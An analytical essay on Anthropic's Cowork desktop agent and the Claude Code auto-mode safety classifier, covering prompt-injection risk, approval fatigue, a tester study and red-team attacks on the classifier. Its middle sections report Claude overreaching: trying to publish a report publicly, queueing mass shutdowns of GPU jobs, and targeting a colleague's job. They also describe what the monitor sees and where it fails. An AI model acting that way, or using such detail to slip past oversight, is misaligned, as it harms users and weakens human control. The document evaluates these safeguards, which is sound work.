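*Cowork, l'agent de Claude quitte votre PC* (Legouge, 2026) reports that on October 6, 2026, Anthropic moved new Cowork tasks on the Pro and Max plans to its own servers and removed the option to run them only on the user's computer. Tasks already running locally could continue there. Each new session gets a temporary environment that cannot reach the user's home or company network but can reach connected folders through the desktop app. When Claude opens a local file, Anthropic's servers process it.

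Anthropic's current help page, *Use Claude Cowork safely*, is much more careful than the 2025 sandbox announcement. It explains that isolation limits where Claude's code runs but "doesn't limit what Claude reads or does." A session on a perfectly isolated server can still send an email if the user has connected an email account.

### Control of the real desktop

Desktop control has no such boundary, because Claude works in applications where the user may already be logged in. It doesn't run in the dedicated virtual machine that Anthropic recommended for computer use in 2024, and the user is largely responsible for keeping sensitive data away from Claude.

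According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, Claude first looks for a connector, a direct link to a service such as Gmail or Slack. If there is none, it may use a browser, and it clicks and types in desktop applications only after those options. Anthropic says it chose this order for speed and reliability, but the order can also reduce exposure, because a calendar connector, for example, does not show Claude whatever else is on the screen. *Claude Cowork gets a built-in browser* adds a browser inside the desktop app that keeps the user's own tabs and logins out of Claude's reach.

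On the desktop, Claude asks permission before using each application. Anthropic blocks investment, trading and cryptocurrency apps by default, and users can block others. To detect signs of prompt injection, Anthropic also scans the model's activations, which are its internal signals as it processes the screen.

These limits do not replace a sandbox. Through an approved app, Claude can open, change or delete files outside the folders connected to Cowork, and the rule requiring permission for permanent deletions does not apply. Its screenshots can include the user's or other people's private information. Anthropic trains Claude to avoid trading stocks and entering sensitive data, but warns that this training is not a guarantee.

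Anthropic advises users not to give Claude access to banking, healthcare or government apps, and to close sensitive files before starting. It also strongly advises against using desktop control for legal documents, medical information or financial accounts. These warnings cover much more than the default blocks Anthropic names, so most of the protection depends on users reading and following the advice.

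Anthropic has been more cautious with businesses. *Anthropic Brings Claude Computer Use to Business Plans* (Faisal, 2026) reports that desktop control reached the Team and Enterprise plans in beta on November 20, 2026, and was off by default until an organisation's owner enabled it.

On November 5, Anthropic began offering US subscribers a beta called Personal Finance, which links Claude to their bank, credit card, loan and investment accounts. The release notes describe seeing balances and asking questions, which is much less risky than letting Claude operate a bank's website. But anyone using both products has to understand why Anthropic encourages linking accounts to Claude and warns against letting it operate a bank's website.

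### Who should notice an attack?

When Cowork launched, Anthropic's help page told users to "monitor Claude for suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection." Willison, who had made a similar objection to the Chrome pilot, said it was unfair to ask this of people who don't program. He still thought Anthropic was being honest about the risks and probably had impressive defences. Ars Technica wrote in *Anthropic launches Cowork, a Claude Code-like for general computing* (2026) that developers who use Claude Code can generally be expected to understand the risks, but less technical users might not foresee them.

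Anthropic holds that everyone involved shares responsibility. In April 2026 it wrote that its safeguards were "not a guarantee" and that security also depended on the tools, data and permissions that customers gave an agent. As of November 2026, Anthropic still asks users on the Cowork help page to watch for suspicious actions, and tells them they remain responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf, including messages, purchases and scheduled tasks.

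The page now offers more practical advice. It says users need not check every command, but should stop a task if Claude opens files or websites they never mentioned, or if the work grows beyond what they asked for. A user can spot an unexpected website without knowing how to program, but only while watching, and the page acknowledges that Claude could act on injected instructions before anyone notices.

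Anthropic also promotes these products as tools that users don't have to watch. It suggested that Claude could prepare a morning briefing on the user's computer while the user was on the train. Scheduled Cowork tasks can run while the computer is off, so Anthropic advises keeping sensitive data and consequential actions out of them. *Here's how both Claude and you can use the same computer simultaneously* (Gangwar, September 2026) reported that Claude could work in the background while the user did something else. Working this way is convenient, but users are more likely to miss an attack.

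Willison has the better argument about spotting attacks. Anthropic's engineers accepted much of his premise when they decided that Cowork users shouldn't have to judge shell commands. It is more reasonable to hold users responsible for what they share, because anyone can keep their tax returns out of a folder they give to Claude. But even that choice can have effects they wouldn't expect. If a user approves an email app but not a browser, Anthropic can stop Claude from seeing the browser window, but it can't stop a link from opening there when Claude clicks it in an email.

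## Auto mode: replacing the user's approval with a classifier

Anthropic can follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish, so it can check how closely people supervise the agent. Its study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) describes how much freedom users gave Claude in late 2025 and early 2026.

### How closely users supervised Claude

Anthropic measured how long Claude works in each turn before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the median stayed close to 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

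The length of the longest turns rose smoothly rather than jumping when new models came out, so Anthropic thought that growing trust and more ambitious tasks explained part of the increase. After mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic did not know why, but suggested two possible reasons. The number of users had doubled by mid-February, and people may have gone back from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work.

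People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic concluded that newcomers have little need to interrupt because they approve each step, whereas experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. It argued that oversight depends on "being in a position to intervene when it matters", and advised policymakers not to require human approval of every action.

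Interruptions are weak evidence of safety, although that is a reasonable account of how programmers work. The Decoder was more skeptical of the same figures, writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Experienced users still let about 91% of turns run without interruption. Most of the interruptions also seem to have had little to do with danger. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some users interrupted because they had the help they needed or because they wanted to do the next step themselves.

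Other explanations could account for the pattern. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input anyway, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. Claude Code's settings at the time also pushed newcomers towards approving each action. Anthropic acknowledged most of these problems, and that it had studied only its own customers, nearly all of whom were writing software. Programmers can test code before releasing it, but Anthropic expected the shift to be slower or to look different in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

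### Approval fatigue

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August, Anthropic put the figure at 97%. It blamed approval fatigue, the tendency of people who see many prompts to approve them without reading.

A high approval rate does not prove this by itself. Most of the commands Claude proposes are harmless, so even a careful reader would approve nearly all of them. Anthropic pointed out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which shows they push back on some requests. But people reject plans, even safe ones, because they would prefer another approach, so the approval rates for commands and plans would differ even if everyone read every prompt.

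Users' settings are better evidence. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. So for many users, the alternative to an automated reviewer was no reviewer. The blogger thezvi made much the same argument for auto mode in *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #7*. He did not consider it entirely safe, but he argued that many people had already been clicking yes without thinking.

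### What the classifier checks

The classifier in auto mode is a language model. Before a command runs, the classifier compares it with what the user asked for and with a list of dangerous actions, such as destroying data, sending it to outsiders or changing systems that other people share. If the classifier blocks a command, Claude receives the reason and should look for a safer route or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Some actions skip the classifier, including reading files and editing files inside the project, where developers can review the changes afterwards.

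Anthropic designed the classifier mainly to catch honest mistakes and overeager behaviour, in which Claude understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would accept. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user said "cancel my job" and Claude tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to a colleague. The classifier therefore treats anything Claude decides on its own as unauthorised until the user approves it.

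Anthropic shows the classifier the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions, but not Claude's explanations, so that Claude cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision. It also leaves out the web pages and files Claude has read, because these might contain injected instructions. The probes scan that material separately. Because of these omissions, the classifier sometimes cannot tell whether Claude found a detail or made it up. Anthropic has since given the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

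Anthropic's staff use auto mode by default, and the company has described some of the actions that auto mode stopped. When Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. In another long session, it tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 computing units and queued deletions that would have taken down hundreds of processors (GPUs) that were running AI training jobs. A user who had stopped reading the prompts could easily have approved either action.

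In Anthropic's March tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overreached.

The 17% comes from only nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or somebody later flagged, so it leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic had also used the same cases to choose between designs, so the classifier may do worse on new ones.

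In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Someone who asks Claude to tidy up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to Claude overwriting the project's history. A careful user has an advantage here because they know what they meant. Anthropic acknowledged this, calling auto mode a substantial improvement for people who skip permission checks but "arguably a regression" for those who review every action carefully.

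### The study of 1,053 testers

By August, Anthropic was making the stronger claim that auto mode was at least as safe as a typical user's approvals. Its main evidence was an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor to do coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so the dangerous command could not run.

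The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
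| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

There is little sign here that people catch the dangerous commands a classifier misses. Adding the testers' decisions to auto mode's would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only about 5% of those it let through, where a second reviewer would have been most useful. As Willison noted, auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

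The experiment gives direct evidence of fatigue. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. But fatigue can't be the main reason for the testers' low score, because they approved roughly five out of six dangerous commands even early on.

The testers may have had less reason to care than developers protecting their own work, who have more to lose and know more about it. The code was not theirs, the environment existed only for the study, and a tester who noticed an alarming command could reasonably have assumed that it would do no harm. But people often take more care when they know that someone is evaluating them, and the approval rate in real use does not suggest that users are vigilant. I expect developers in their own projects to do better than 13.6%, but they would have to do far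 better to match 89%.

The low average may also conceal a careful minority. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the result could mean that everyone catches about one in seven, or that one person in seven catches nearly all of them and the others catch none. Testing each person several times would have helped to distinguish these possibilities. If such a minority exists, switching to auto mode would be less safe for them than continuing to review commands themselves.

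The choice of command probably favoured the classifier too. A clearly dangerous command tests whether people are paying attention, but not whether an ordinary-looking deletion can be recognised as what the user wanted. That judgement is harder, and auto mode had struggled with it in March. The study is strong evidence that auto mode works better than inattentive approval, but it doesn't refute Anthropic's earlier warning about replacing careful review, which it didn't measure.

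### Real sessions and simulated attacks

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and judged how explicitly the user had asked for it. A grade of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Harm graded 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

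This comparison benefits from covering people's real work, but users chose their own modes. If developers kept manual approval for their riskiest projects, manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if both modes were equally safe.

The rate of harm among flagged sessions also depends on how many sessions are flagged. Suppose there were 1,000 sessions in each mode. If the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and six of those contained serious harm, the rate would be 6%. If they flagged 300 auto mode sessions and seven of those contained serious harm, the rate would be 2.3%, even though auto mode had led to more harm overall. Anthropic did not publish how often its systems flagged sessions in each mode, so readers cannot rule this out. The result fits the claim that auto mode prevents harm, but it is much weaker evidence than the experiment.

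Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting simulated attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier. Apollo then tested it again with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. In this second test, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

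The improvement on unseen attacks matters most, because it suggests that Anthropic did more than patch the examples it received. Apollo designed the attacks to find auto mode's weaknesses, so the 7% is not an estimate of how often it fails in ordinary use. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026), an independent evaluation, found more misses than Anthropic had reported.

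### From an option to the default

Anthropic released auto mode on March 24, 2026, as a research preview that Team plan customers could switch on, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). At the time, Anthropic still recommended using it in isolated environments. Auto mode came to the Pro plan in May, according to Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026), and became generally available to all Claude Code users on July 10.

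On August 14, less than five months after the launch, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. Hall (2026) reported the change the same day in *PSA*. Users who had already set a different default kept it, though some saw a prompt to switch. Enterprise customers and those using Claude through its API or a cloud provider still had to opt in.

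Anthropic soon made auto mode the built-in starting mode beyond those four plans. The change applies from version 2.1.283 of Claude Code, to sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) described it as already in effect on September 28. The documentation still listed auto mode as the starting mode in early December, although users and organisations can choose another.

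Anthropic made the change partly for safety and partly so that Claude could work for hours without waiting for approvals. It reported that auto mode users on business plans completed about 25% more proposed code changes. Auto mode may not have caused the whole difference, since keen users may have been the first to adopt it. But Anthropic clearly benefits when customers can give Claude longer tasks.

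On October 22, Anthropic announced that the following week auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing the default for their organisations. The Chrome extension already had a similar automatic mode, which Anthropic describes in its permissions guide.

Anthropic said it had used its findings to strengthen auto mode across all its products, but the published data came only from Claude Code, so the evidence for this wider change is thinner. Office workers may be worse than programmers at judging shell commands, which would strengthen the case for a classifier. But many decisions in other apps are easier for them. They can usually tell whether an email is going to the right client, and they often know things about that client that the classifier does not. A mistaken email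 is also harder to undo than a mistaken edit to code under version control. Anthropic would need a similar experiment with emails, documents and calendars to show that its result applies to them too.

Anthropic's one exception to its general advice is high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on, where it still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves. Its documentation also suggests manual mode for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. Users now have to remember to leave the default mode before starting such work, and they then face the same prompts that the testers read so badly. Those who follow the advice would do well to focus on the plan and the few commands that could do lasting damage, because they will probably have stopped reading by the fiftieth prompt.
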